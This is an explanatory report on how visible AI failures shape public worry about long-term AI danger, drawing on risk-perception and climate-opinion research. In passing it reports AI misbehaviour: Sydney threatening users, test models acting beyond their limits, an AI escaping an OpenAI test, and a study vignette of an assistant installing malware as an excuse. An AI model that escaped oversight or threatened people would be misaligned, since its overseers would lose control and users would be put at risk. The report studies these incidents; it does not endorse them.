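# How today's AI failures affect public concern about long-term AI danger

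## What is the claim about present AI failures and future danger?

People worry about the artificial intelligence (AI) they already encounter, mostly chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some also worry about AI that nobody has built yet. *Long-term AI danger* means severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, up to loss of human control or human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models straying so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The concern is older than chatbots. The policy institute Brookings points to a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, and to a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

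Nobody can examine future AI systems yet, so people who want to judge the long-term danger from AI have to reason from something else, and the most familiar evidence is the AI they already use. Chatbots produce *hallucinations*, false statements that an AI model presents as fact. They also fail at questions a child could answer, and in 2026 some models under test acted outside the limits their developers had set. A *present failure* is any visible error or misbehaviour by an AI system now in use or under test. Whether present failures make people more or less worried about long-term AI danger is a psychological question, separate from whether people are right to draw conclusions from them.

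### Why a failure might reassure

The main claim is that people judge what AI may become by the mistakes it makes today, so visible flaws make long-term danger seem remote. For example, ChatGPT miscounted the r's in "strawberry" in the same period in which it passed a business-school exam. A user who sees the miscount concludes that the system is not clever. It then seems safe, because the frightening scenarios require an AI that can outwit people. People who worry about AI agree that the danger depends on ability. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who holds that the real risk "isn't malice but competence".

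There is some experimental evidence that people form a low opinion of a whole AI system after one silly mistake. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence of low overall ability.

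Experts can reason in a similar way. According to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*, Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Meta, called the existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024 and had earlier said that AI would first have to become smarter than a house cat. His complaint was that AI understands the real world poorly, a more serious limit than miscounting letters, but he too was inferring from present limits that the danger is remote.

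Other observers think the public is making a mistake here. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and based their opinion on silly errors, according to The Decoder's summary, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, though people naturally assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. The press may have the same effect on people who hardly use AI. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, objects to articles that portray chatbots as "perennially prone to hallucinations". Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company and so has a stake in high opinions of AI, wrote in VentureBeat that casual users judged OpenAI's GPT-5 model by its "surface flaws". He argues in *AI denial is becoming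 an enterprise risk* that denying AI's progress leaves society less prepared for the risks. These are commentators' impressions of what other people think, which are weak evidence of public opinion.

Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that even a sinister AI failure can make future danger seem smaller. Its example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users. Many people hope for a "warning shot", an early incident that alerts everyone before real harm occurs. But an incident counts as a warning only if it does little damage, so the system involved will usually be too weak to carry out its threat. It will look amateurish or even adorable, like a small child who coldly announces that he will kill you. Developers then patch the bug, users turn it into memes, and people worry less than before. Gwern therefore calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact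 or observation". The nuclear near misses of the Cold War, for example, frightened some people and persuaded others that the system worked. The argument relies on one chatbot and a handful of analogies, and the near-miss comparison is consistent with failures causing alarm as well as complacency.

### Why a failure might alarm

The rival claim is that the same incidents raise concern because they show that AI is unsafe. Early in 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced millions of sexualised edits of people's photos, some of them of minors, because users asked for them. xAI tried to patch the feature after a backlash. Chicago Policy Review asks how likely it is that developers can control AI that may become smarter than humans, if Musk cannot reliably stop these edits. Neural networks, the technology behind these systems, learn their behaviour from examples, so engineers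 cannot fix a failure by finding and deleting a line of code. If developers build the next generation the same way, they will still lack control, and the stakes will be higher. After an AI escaped during an OpenAI test in July 2026, Common Dreams quoted a researcher who called the escape a "quintessential warning shot", though Gwern expects people not to see such incidents that way.

Experimental evidence suggests that one AI's misconduct lowers people's opinions of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave about 720 Americans a short story about a chatbot or a human assistant at work. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment, as an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software according to the rules. People who read the malicious version rated chatbots or human assistants in general, depending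 on the story, as more likely to act immorally. In a second experiment, with 684 people, misconduct by a single named AI lowered opinions of all AIs, but the same misconduct by a named human did not lower opinions of all humans. The ratings concerned moral character, and the researchers did not ask what participants expected of far more capable systems.

### Two kinds of failure

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of failure in mind. In this report, a *capability failure* is when a system cannot do what the user wanted, as when it miscounts letters or invents a source. A *control failure* is when a capable system does something its operators did not want or authorise, such as sabotaging a computer. A Fortune article (2026) observes that models that give wrong answers are said to "hallucinate", while those that break their bounds are said to "escape" or "go rogue".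 It quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such human language makes the problem of control harder. Grok is a less clear case because it competently did what its users asked, but this went against what xAI wanted once the scandal broke. By the definition above, that is a control failure, at least from the moment of the patch.

The reassuring claim rests mostly on capability failures, and the alarming claim mostly on control failures. But some failures have the opposite effect. Sydney's threats were a control failure that people found funny, and a lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case, which is a capability failure, may well decide that AI companies sell unsafe products.

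### What it means to be more worried

*Risk perception* is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, and how much they worry about it. Someone can rate a danger high on one of these and low on another. For example, they may believe that human extinction would be as bad as anything could be, put the chance at 5%, and not worry about it.

One explanation for the lost feeling is *psychological distance*: how far away something feels from the self, here and now. Trope and Liberman's *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) sets out four dimensions, which *Climate Change From a Distance* applies to global warming as the questions of when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. AI has everyday examples of each:

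- **Time.** A chatbot's wrong answer this morning is near; a system that might exist in 2045 is far.
- **Space.** A driverless taxi that blocks your own street is near; one that blocks a street on another continent is far.
- **Social distance.** A faked video of your sister is near; a faked video of a foreign politician is far.
- **Likelihood.** An invented reference that you have just caught is a fact; a machine that refuses to let anyone switch it off feels like a film plot.

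According to Trope and Liberman's construal-level theory, people think of distant things abstractly and near things concretely. Present AI failures tend to be near in time, space, social distance and likelihood, while long-term AI danger tends to be far on most of these dimensions, so it is an open question whether concern about one carries over to the other.

### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on such questions comes from *survey experiments*, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in answers that is too big to be luck must come from the texts. The study by Manoli and colleagues is a survey experiment.

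*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a large shift among people at a Harvard book talk on existential risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. But these people had chosen to attend, their median estimate was already high, and the study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk.

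Researchers usually state the size of an effect in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants worked with an AI lie detector that was either more or less accurate. Those with the less accurate AI agreed more strongly that AI does worse than the average human, averaging 6.67 against 6.06 in the other group. Individual answers had an SD of about 2 points, so the 0.61-point gap is roughly 0.31 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group outscores a random person from the second about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference is real, but the two groups overlap heavily, and it takes many people to detect differences like this reliably.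 Manoli and colleagues calculated that they needed 787 people to detect a small effect.

### How both claims can hold

Suppose a person's sense of the danger is the product of two beliefs:

perceived danger = (chance that AI becomes very capable) × (chance of severe harm if it does)

A present failure can push these in opposite directions. It makes AI look weaker, which lowers the first number, and it makes AI look less safe, which raises the second. With invented figures for two people, Ana and Ben, who start from the same place:

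| | Very capable AI | Severe harm if so | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the failure | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Ana, after it | 0.45 | 0.15 | 6.75% |
| Ben, after it | 0.30 | 0.12 | 3.6% |

Ana and Ben have both learned that AI is clumsier and less safe than they thought, yet Ana is now more concerned and Ben less. The difference comes from the ratios by which their numbers changed. Ana multiplies her first number by 0.9 and her second by 1.5, so her concern is 1.35 times what it was. Ben multiplies his by 0.6 and 1.2, so his concern is 0.72 times what it was. With his first number down to 0.30, his second would have to reach almost 0.17 to return his concern to its original level.

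If as many people react like Ana as like Ben, average concern may hardly change after a failure even though opinions shift a good deal. A survey that asks only "how worried are you?" will detect almost none of that shift. Some control failures may not have these opposing effects, since a model that breaks out of a test displays skill as well as disobedience and could raise people's estimates of both.

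The split is natural enough, though people do not really multiply probabilities in their heads and the model leaves out worry as a feeling. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Chicago Policy Review cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. They separately gave an average 9% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad" for humanity.

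How far the first number falls depends on what else a person has seen, and the news in late 2026 included both striking successes and plain failures. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checkers by the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Within days it was general news, under headlines such as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Three days before the announcement, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) had put the hallucination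 rate of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. This rate is the share of questions beyond the model's knowledge on which it guesses wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. If it got 60 of 100 hard questions right, it would give a false answer to about 24 of the other 40, so the figure does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. The same model ranks second in the firm's overall index and second for accuracy on factual questions, so a user can see both great ability and a plain flaw in the same product. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people also read too much into AI's successes on tasks that humans find hard, so a headline about a proof may raise the first number just as a miscounted letter lowers it.

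### The links that need testing

Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from September 2026, describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory", and contrasts a manager who uses it for emails and searches with an Anthropic employee who watches it improve all day. Several things have to happen in turn before the manager's bad experience with a chatbot can change anyone's view of that trajectory.

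The manager has to notice the failure and think less of the system that made it. Experiments have covered this part best, though their results do not quite agree. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI that drew diagrams with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. More errors led to less use. Anthis and colleagues were surprised to find that errors on easy tasks did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones, which is in some tension with the results of Dreyfuss and Raux.

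That lower opinion of today's system then has to change what people expect of later ones, but plenty of people could think ChatGPT foolish and still expect its successors to be brilliant. The failure also has to change how safe people expect very capable AI to be. The evidence that one AI's failure affects views of all AIs is suggestive, but it doesn't cover future AI. Finally, the changed beliefs have to make people worry. Even someone who now thinks the danger is greater may not worry more if it feels psychologically distant. A study of the whole chain would randomly assign participants to read about one of several failures or none, then ask how likely they think very capable AI is, how likely it is to be unsafe if built, and how worried they are.

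## Can a present event change worry about a distant danger?

Experiments with AI have mostly covered the early steps between a chatbot's mistake and worry about future AI. The best evidence on the later steps comes from research on other hazards. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the risk of floods, nuclear accidents and global warming, and they have found that a single event can make people judge a future danger as more or less serious. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, which lead to different predictions about AI failures.

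### Judging by examples

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, to estimate how likely two friends are to divorce, you might think of similar couples and notice how many of them split up. The heuristic works fairly well because common things are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to remember.

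In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. A majority, 105 people, chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median guess was that the letters appear first twice as often as third. All five are more common in third position, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

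People may also judge deadly risks by how easily examples come to mind. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of an American civic group to judge how often people die from 41 causes. Participants overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones, and exaggerated certain causes regardless of how common they were. Students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. The usual explanation is that dramatic deaths get more news coverage and so are easier to recall. Pachur, in *The perception of dramatic risks*, accepts that the coverage is biased but disputes that people's judgments are. If Pachur is right, vivid stories about AI may distort public opinion less than commentators assume.

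No AI has yet permanently escaped human control, so nobody can remember an example. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge unprecedented events by imagining how the present could lead to them. If no plausible story comes to mind, the event seems impossible, and a single compelling story can make it seem likely. They mention that many people who see a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war leave thinking that accidental war is more probable, although they have learned nothing about real missiles. They base this example on common experience, not an experiment.

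Experience can also limit what people are able to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Someone who has never seen an AI do anything worse than invent a reference might set a similar limit on the AI harms they worry about.

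In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman think the students worked out the first few steps and extrapolated from them, which would explain why the group that started with small numbers guessed lower. People who judge the future of AI from its clumsy early products may likewise underestimate how far it will advance, though the experiment tested only arithmetic.

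### Answering an easier question

Availability is one case of *attribute substitution*, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Similarly, someone asked how dangerous AI will be in thirty years may instead report how clever or unsettling it seems today.

The best-documented parallel is the effect of the day's weather on opinions about global warming. *Local Warming* (Li, Johnson and Zaval, 2011) reports three studies that asked residents of the United States and Australia for their views on global warming and whether that day was warmer or colder than usual. People who thought it was warmer than usual believed more firmly in global warming, worried more about it and gave more money to a charity that fights it, even though one day's local temperature is almost no evidence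 about the global climate.

An alternative explanation is that people who already believe in global warming are more likely to notice the heat. To rule this out, the researchers used the recorded temperature, which people's opinions can't affect. Their method, *instrumental variable regression*, keeps only the part of people's impressions that the real temperature explains. That part predicted their beliefs about the climate.

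Zaval, Keenan and colleagues (2014), in *How warm days increase belief in global warming*, ran five more studies to find out why. On unusually warm days, people overestimated how often such days had happened before, and this raised their belief in global warming. Today's heat seems to make earlier hot days come to mind, so availability and attribute substitution work together here. The effect also appeared when the question said "climate change", which suggests it didn't come just from the word "warming" making people think of heat. It persisted even when the researchers explained to some participants why local weather isn't good evidence about the global climate, which suggests it didn't come just from a sincere mistake about that evidence.

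A present event can change concern about a distant danger, but the effect is small. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (Egan and Mullin, 2012) matched American survey answers to local weather records. For every 3.1°F (1.7°C) by which the previous week had been warmer than normal, people were one percentage point more likely to agree that there is solid evidence of global warming. By that estimate, a week 10°F above normal would raise agreement by only about three points.

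### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

Studies disagree about whether short or long spells of weather affect opinion. *Blowin' in the Wind* (Hamilton and Stampone, 2013) used about 5,000 telephone interviews from New Hampshire and found that belief in human-caused climate change rose and fell with the temperature on the day of the interview and the day before. Temperatures over longer periods had a weaker effect. *How do people update?* (Deryugina, 2013) found in national polls that unusual temperatures made a difference when they lasted between a month and a year, but not when they lasted between a day and two weeks.

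The two studies also differ on who changes their mind. In New Hampshire, the effect was concentrated among people who identified with neither party, while Deryugina found it only among conservatives. In both, politics affected who responded to the weather. In the United States, party identity predicts opinions about climate change much better than temperature does. This may be because people who identify with a party can adopt its position instead of judging by the weather.

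*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect. The papers were hard to compare because they measured weather and opinion in so many different ways. The early laboratory and survey results are therefore good evidence that attribute substitution happens, but not that it has a large long-term effect on public opinion.

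People also get used to unusual weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies*, analysed more than two billion posts on Twitter. Unusual temperatures made people post about the weather, but they posted about it less when the same temperatures returned year after year. Their sense of normal weather seemed to come from what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. But the mood of their posts remained just as negative in extreme temperatures. The study measured what people talk about and how they feel, not how worried they were about the climate.

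### What an event seems to signal

The mechanisms so far concern what an event brings to mind, while other research concerns what people conclude from it. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, such as how new or controllable they seemed. The ratings fell into two main groups. *Dread* combines a feeling of lacking control with the potential for catastrophe and death. *Unknown* describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their harm or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles scored low. Ordinary people's judgments of risk closely followed the dread ratings, whereas experts' judgments mostly followed the expected number of deaths.

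Some small accidents cause great alarm partly because they have high *signal value*, meaning that people take them as signs of worse to come, regardless of the damage done. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people and change very little, because everyone understands trains. The reactor accident may kill nobody and still frighten the public, because it suggests that the experts neither understand nor control the technology. The paper lists other events with potentially high signal value and the message people may take from each. For example, a leak at a waste storage site suggests that the managers aren't in control, and an argument among scientists over whether a study is valid suggests that they don't understand the hazard.

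Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released. Yet the accident led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors around the world. They add that it "may even have increased" concern about other complex technologies, including genetic engineering. If so, an accident in one technology raised fears about others that resemble it less than future AI resembles today's. But this was a conjecture, and they call their whole theory a "fledgling conceptual framework" for others to test.

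### How news of an event spreads

Most people hear about a distant accident from others, and each person who passes on the news can change it. Kasperson and colleagues compare society to a stereo receiver that strengthens some signals and weakens others. Scientists, journalists, activists, officials and friends act as "stations" that can make a danger seem larger or smaller than technical experts judge it to be, a process called the *social amplification of risk*.

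Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that may matter: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it brings to mind. Even accurate and balanced coverage can amplify a risk if there is a lot of it, because reassuring claims may not cancel frightening ones. They cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who said it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Public disputes among experts tend to increase concern if people already fear the hazard.

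The same process can also make people worry less about a risk. In the 1980s the American public showed little concern about indoor radon, smoking or driving without a seat belt, though all three were well-documented dangers. Direct experience can also reassure people. Most people drive every day without an accident, so driving feels safe, whereas people who have lived through a tornado tend to fear the next one. Everyday use of a chatbot is probably more like driving, because most conversations end without harm and the mistakes are usually minor.

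Alarm about one product can also spread to its rivals. Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made the cheese. In an experiment by Manoli and colleagues, misconduct by one AI similarly lowered people's opinions of all AIs.

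### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley call an event a *near miss* if it could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In their 2008 paper, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss. Both students and NASA staff rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much more highly than after a failure. They judged the decisions by their outcomes, even though the same decisions could have led to failure with less luck.

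A later experiment tested whether near misses also lead people to take more risks. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a severe dust storm. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often the wheels fail, but told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a later article by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, reports that three quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, although both groups knew that the chance of failure was 40%. The near-miss information apparently didn't change participants' estimate of the risk, but it made the risk feel more acceptable.

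The researchers found the same pattern with hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that news of earlier near misses can lower people's sense of risk more than it should. In Dillon and Tinsley (2015), *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, people who read about a harmless earlier near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about the past or people who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless version seems to have made them more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices.

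*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) indicates that a near miss can raise or lower concern, depending on how people interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two interpretations "resilient" and "vulnerable". If a few trees happen to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe (resilient) or that the mud almost destroyed it (vulnerable). Dillon found that people who adopt the resilient interpretation prepare less for the next hazard, but that a reminder of the harm that almost happened counteracts this.

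*The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation* (Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 241 residents of the Milan area about a real near miss. The river Seveso flooded parts of Milan an average of 2.6 times a year between 1976 and 2016, but it stayed within its banks in autumn 2018, when a violent storm caused floods and landslides across northern Italy. All the residents read about the river's history of flooding. A randomly chosen group also read that it had not flooded in the recent storm, and saw a photo of the dry riverbed. This group rated the risk of future floods at 3.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the others, a small-to-medium difference of about 0.38 SD. The difference did not vary significantly between people who lived in flood-prone districts and people who didn't, so personal experience of floods seemed to do little to reduce the effect.

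The change in belief did not clearly affect what people planned to do. In the flood-prone districts, intentions to protect their homes averaged 3.04 in the near-miss group and 2.99 in the other group, and the overall difference was not significant. Bogani and colleagues found only an indirect effect, in a statistical model where lower perceived risk was associated with less expected damage, which was in turn associated with weaker intentions. The near-miss group was not necessarily irrational, because a river that does not flood in a severe storm gives some evidence that it will not flood in the next one.

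It also isn't clear what a near miss changes. Dillon believes it changes how dangerous people think the event would be, not how likely they think it is. But Bogani and colleagues measured risk with two questions about how likely or frequent floods would be, and those ratings fell. If the same uncertainty applies to AI, a failure that ends harmlessly might make a catastrophe seem less likely, or equally likely but less frightening.

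### Predictions for AI failures

The table shows how these mechanisms predict two AI failures would affect worry about long-term AI danger, though the research behind them concerns other hazards. In the first, a capability failure, a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer notices before filing it. In the second, a control failure, an AI model breaks out of a test, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026, and engineers stop it before it does serious damage.

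| Mechanism | Chatbot invents a court case | Model breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Worry falls, because clumsy AI comes to mind more easily than cunning AI | Worry rises, because people can now picture a loss of control, though perhaps only on the scale they have seen |
| Attribute substitution | Worry falls if people ask themselves "Is AI clever?" | Worry rises if people ask themselves "Does AI obey?" |
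| Signal value | Little change, because the error is familiar | Worry rises, because the event is strange and suggests that developers lack control |
| Social amplification | Little change or a fall, if people mostly share the error as a joke | Worry rises with dramatic coverage and public disputes among experts |
| Near miss | Worry falls if the lawyer thinks "I caught it", and rises if the lawyer thinks "I almost filed it" | Worry falls if people think "the safeguards worked", and rises if they think "it got out" |

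Under most of the mechanisms, a control failure should raise worry. The main exception is the resilient reading of a near miss, in which people take it as evidence that the safeguards work. A company that stops an escape has good reason to encourage that reading. Even then, the effect may be mixed, because people who trust the safeguards may still be struck by how much skill the attempt took.

The mechanisms' predictions differ more for capability failures. Attribute substitution predicts that a silly mistake will reassure people, while signal value predicts that a familiar mistake will have almost no effect. An experiment could test between them by having participants watch a voice assistant make a foolish error, then telling half of them that it runs on an old, weak model. This explanation should weaken the error's effect if people are inferring something from the error, but the effect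 may survive if they are substituting an easy question for a hard one, as the effect of a warm day did when people were told why one day's weather is poor evidence about the climate.

Another test is how long the effect lasts. If a failure works like a warm day, affecting concern only because it is on people's minds, the effect should fade within days or weeks. If it has signal value, meaning that people have learned something about the technology or believe they have, the effect should last longer. To tell the difference, researchers would need to survey people the morning after a failure and ask the same people again a few months later.

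Repetition should weaken the effect under either account. The Twitter study suggests that people stop remarking on events that keep happening, and an event's signal value depends partly on how unfamiliar it is. So the fifth escape from a test should cause less alarm than the first, unless it is worse. By the same reasoning, invented references probably changed opinions more when chatbots were new.

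The evidence for these predictions is uneven. The weather studies test attribute substitution directly, and they imply that a single chatbot error would change long-term worry only slightly. The argument that control failures would have a larger effect relies on signal value, which is supported here mainly by a comparison of historical accidents. Three Mile Island may have changed opinion because of what it signalled, but it also received enormous coverage, and there is no comparison group that had the accident without the coverage.

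### How a cold day differs from a chatbot's error

The comparison with weather has limits. A day's temperature and global warming both concern heat, so a hot day can only suggest more warming and a cold day less. A chatbot's error can make AI look both weaker and less safe, so its effect on concern about long-term danger is less obvious.

One cold day is almost no evidence about the climate, so researchers could treat any effect of the day's temperature on people's opinions about climate change as an error. A failure by today's AI, however, may be evidence about later systems, especially if the same companies build them with similar methods. Someone whose opinion changes after an AI failure may have learned something relevant, so the change alone doesn't show that they substituted an easy question for a hard one.

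People can also blame an AI failure on the company that built and released the system, whereas nobody is responsible for the weather in the temperature studies. Kasperson and colleagues observe that the consequences of an accident often depend less on the deaths and injuries than on whether people can assign blame and whether they think the institutions in charge are adequate. Having someone to blame may therefore make an AI failure more alarming than its direct harm would suggest.

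Finally, the weather is a nearly perfect natural experiment because it affects people who believe in climate change and people who doubt it alike. Exposure to AI failures, however, depends on how much people use AI and what they think of it. People who use chatbots all day see more errors than people who rarely use them, but also more successes. People who distrust AI may avoid it, or may use it mainly to find its mistakes. If a survey finds that people who have seen many failures are more worried than others, or less worried, the failures may not be the cause.

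## Does making a distant danger feel closer raise concern?

Hot days make people slightly more worried about global warming, and campaigners can try to raise concern in a similar way with a *distance-based message*, which is meant to make a danger feel sooner, closer, more likely, or more of a threat to people like the reader. For example, it might describe floods in the reader's own region instead of on another continent. People who want the public to take long-term AI danger seriously may want to use the same technique, and a present AI failure might have the same effect without anyone writing a message. Psychologists have tested distance-based messages about the climate since at least 2008, and the results are less encouraging than the idea suggests.

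### What construal level theory claims

Construal level theory links distance to abstract thinking because people directly experience only what happens to them here and now, and must construct everything else in their minds. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* gives the example of a conference. A year in advance, someone may think of it as a chance to learn about new research, but the day before, they may be thinking about ironing their trousers.

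Abstract thinking tends to concern why people do something, and concrete thinking how they do it. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of "being environmentally friendly", which can mean making the world a better place (abstract) or cycling instead of driving (concrete). According to *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, the link between distance and abstract thinking also works in reverse, so thinking about something abstractly can make it feel further away.

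The theory is about which considerations people use when they judge something, and it does not imply that they care less about distant things. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) illustrates this with two earlier experiments. In one, people who evaluated a policy from a near, concrete perspective relied on incidental information such as other people's opinions, while those with a distant perspective relied on their own values. In the other, people's values better predicted what they intended to do in the distant future, and practical considerations better predicted what they intended to do soon.

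Making a danger feel closer can change each person's support for action without changing the group's average, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose people's support for climate policy, from 0 to 10, is a weighted average of how frightened they feel and how far the science convinces them. When climate change seems near, fear counts for 70% and conviction for 30%, and when it seems distant the weights are reversed. Cara is frightened (8) but doubts the science (2), so her support is 6.2 when climate change seems near and 3.8 when it seems distant. Dev is calm (2) but convinced (8), so his support is 3.8 when it seems near and 6.2 when it seems distant. In a group with equal numbers of people like Cara and Dev, average support is 5 either way.

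By analogy, an AI failure that makes AI danger feel near could lead people to rely more on their immediate feelings. A model breaking out of a test may well frighten them, while a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word is more likely to amuse them.

### How the theory became advice

Surveys since the late 1990s had found that many people saw climate change as a threat to strangers in distant places and in the future. Other research had found that people who feel personally at risk are more willing to act. Communicators concluded from these findings that messages should stress consequences close to home, and guides for campaigners began to recommend this. Keller (2023), in *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?*, reports that guidelines from governments and campaign groups still overwhelmingly recommend it.

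The advice to make a distant danger feel closer takes its terms and its four dimensions of distance from construal level theory, but the claim that closing the distance motivates people does not come from that theory. Brügger and colleagues argue that a distant perspective may even work better for some audiences. People who already have green values tend to act on them more consistently when they take a long view, because they are not thinking about inconveniences such as leaving the car at home.

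### What the surveys found

The best-known survey evidence comes from *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012). Interviewers asked 1,822 people across Great Britain in early 2010 whether climate change would affect their own area and people like them, when Britain would feel its effects, and how certain they thought it was. People who saw climate change as nearer and more certain were more concerned. Together, the answers about distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, a lot for a survey of attitudes.

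The correlation does not show that making climate change feel closer would make people more concerned. People who are already worried may pay more attention to local floods and therefore see the danger as near. A belief that the effects will be enormous could also make people both more concerned and more likely to see the danger as near, since larger effects reach more places, including their own. Spence and colleagues raise this possibility.

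The questions also overlap. The researchers' measure of uncertainty combined several kinds of doubt and included a question on whether people thought the seriousness of climate change was exaggerated. Someone who thinks a danger is exaggerated is almost by definition less concerned about it, so part of the 54% may come from asking similar questions twice. Spence and colleagues also warn that in a one-off survey "causality cannot be identified, only assumed".

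Even the correlations did not always favour nearness. People who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more willing to cut their own energy use, although they were no more concerned. Spence and colleagues therefore suggested that messages should mention serious distant effects as well as local ones, which the simple advice to make the danger feel closer leaves out.

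The same caution applies to AI polls. Even if people who expect powerful AI soon are more worried than others, telling people it is coming soon may not worry them. Testing that requires an experiment, such as the one on AI timelines discussed later.

### What happened when researchers changed the distance

Brügger and colleagues found only four experiments on distance-based climate messages. In one, Americans who read about climate trends in their own region supported climate policies as much as those who read about trends in the whole country. In another, British students saw maps and photographs of flooding in either the UK or continental Europe, and the location made no difference to their attitudes to cutting emissions. A third compared local information, global information and no information, and found no overall difference in concern or intentions.

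The remaining experiment, by Scannell and Gifford (2013), was more encouraging. Canadians who saw a poster about local effects became more engaged with climate change than people who saw no poster, while a poster about global effects made no difference. But the researchers did not directly compare the local and global posters. Some of the local posters also showed different hazards, such as forest fires and beetle infestations, so the hazard may have mattered more than the distance.

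Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 80 British psychology students read a text about climate change that referred either to the UK or to the whole world. Average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 out of 5 among those who read about the UK and 3.54 among those who read about the world. Intentions to cut their own emissions averaged 3.43 in both groups.

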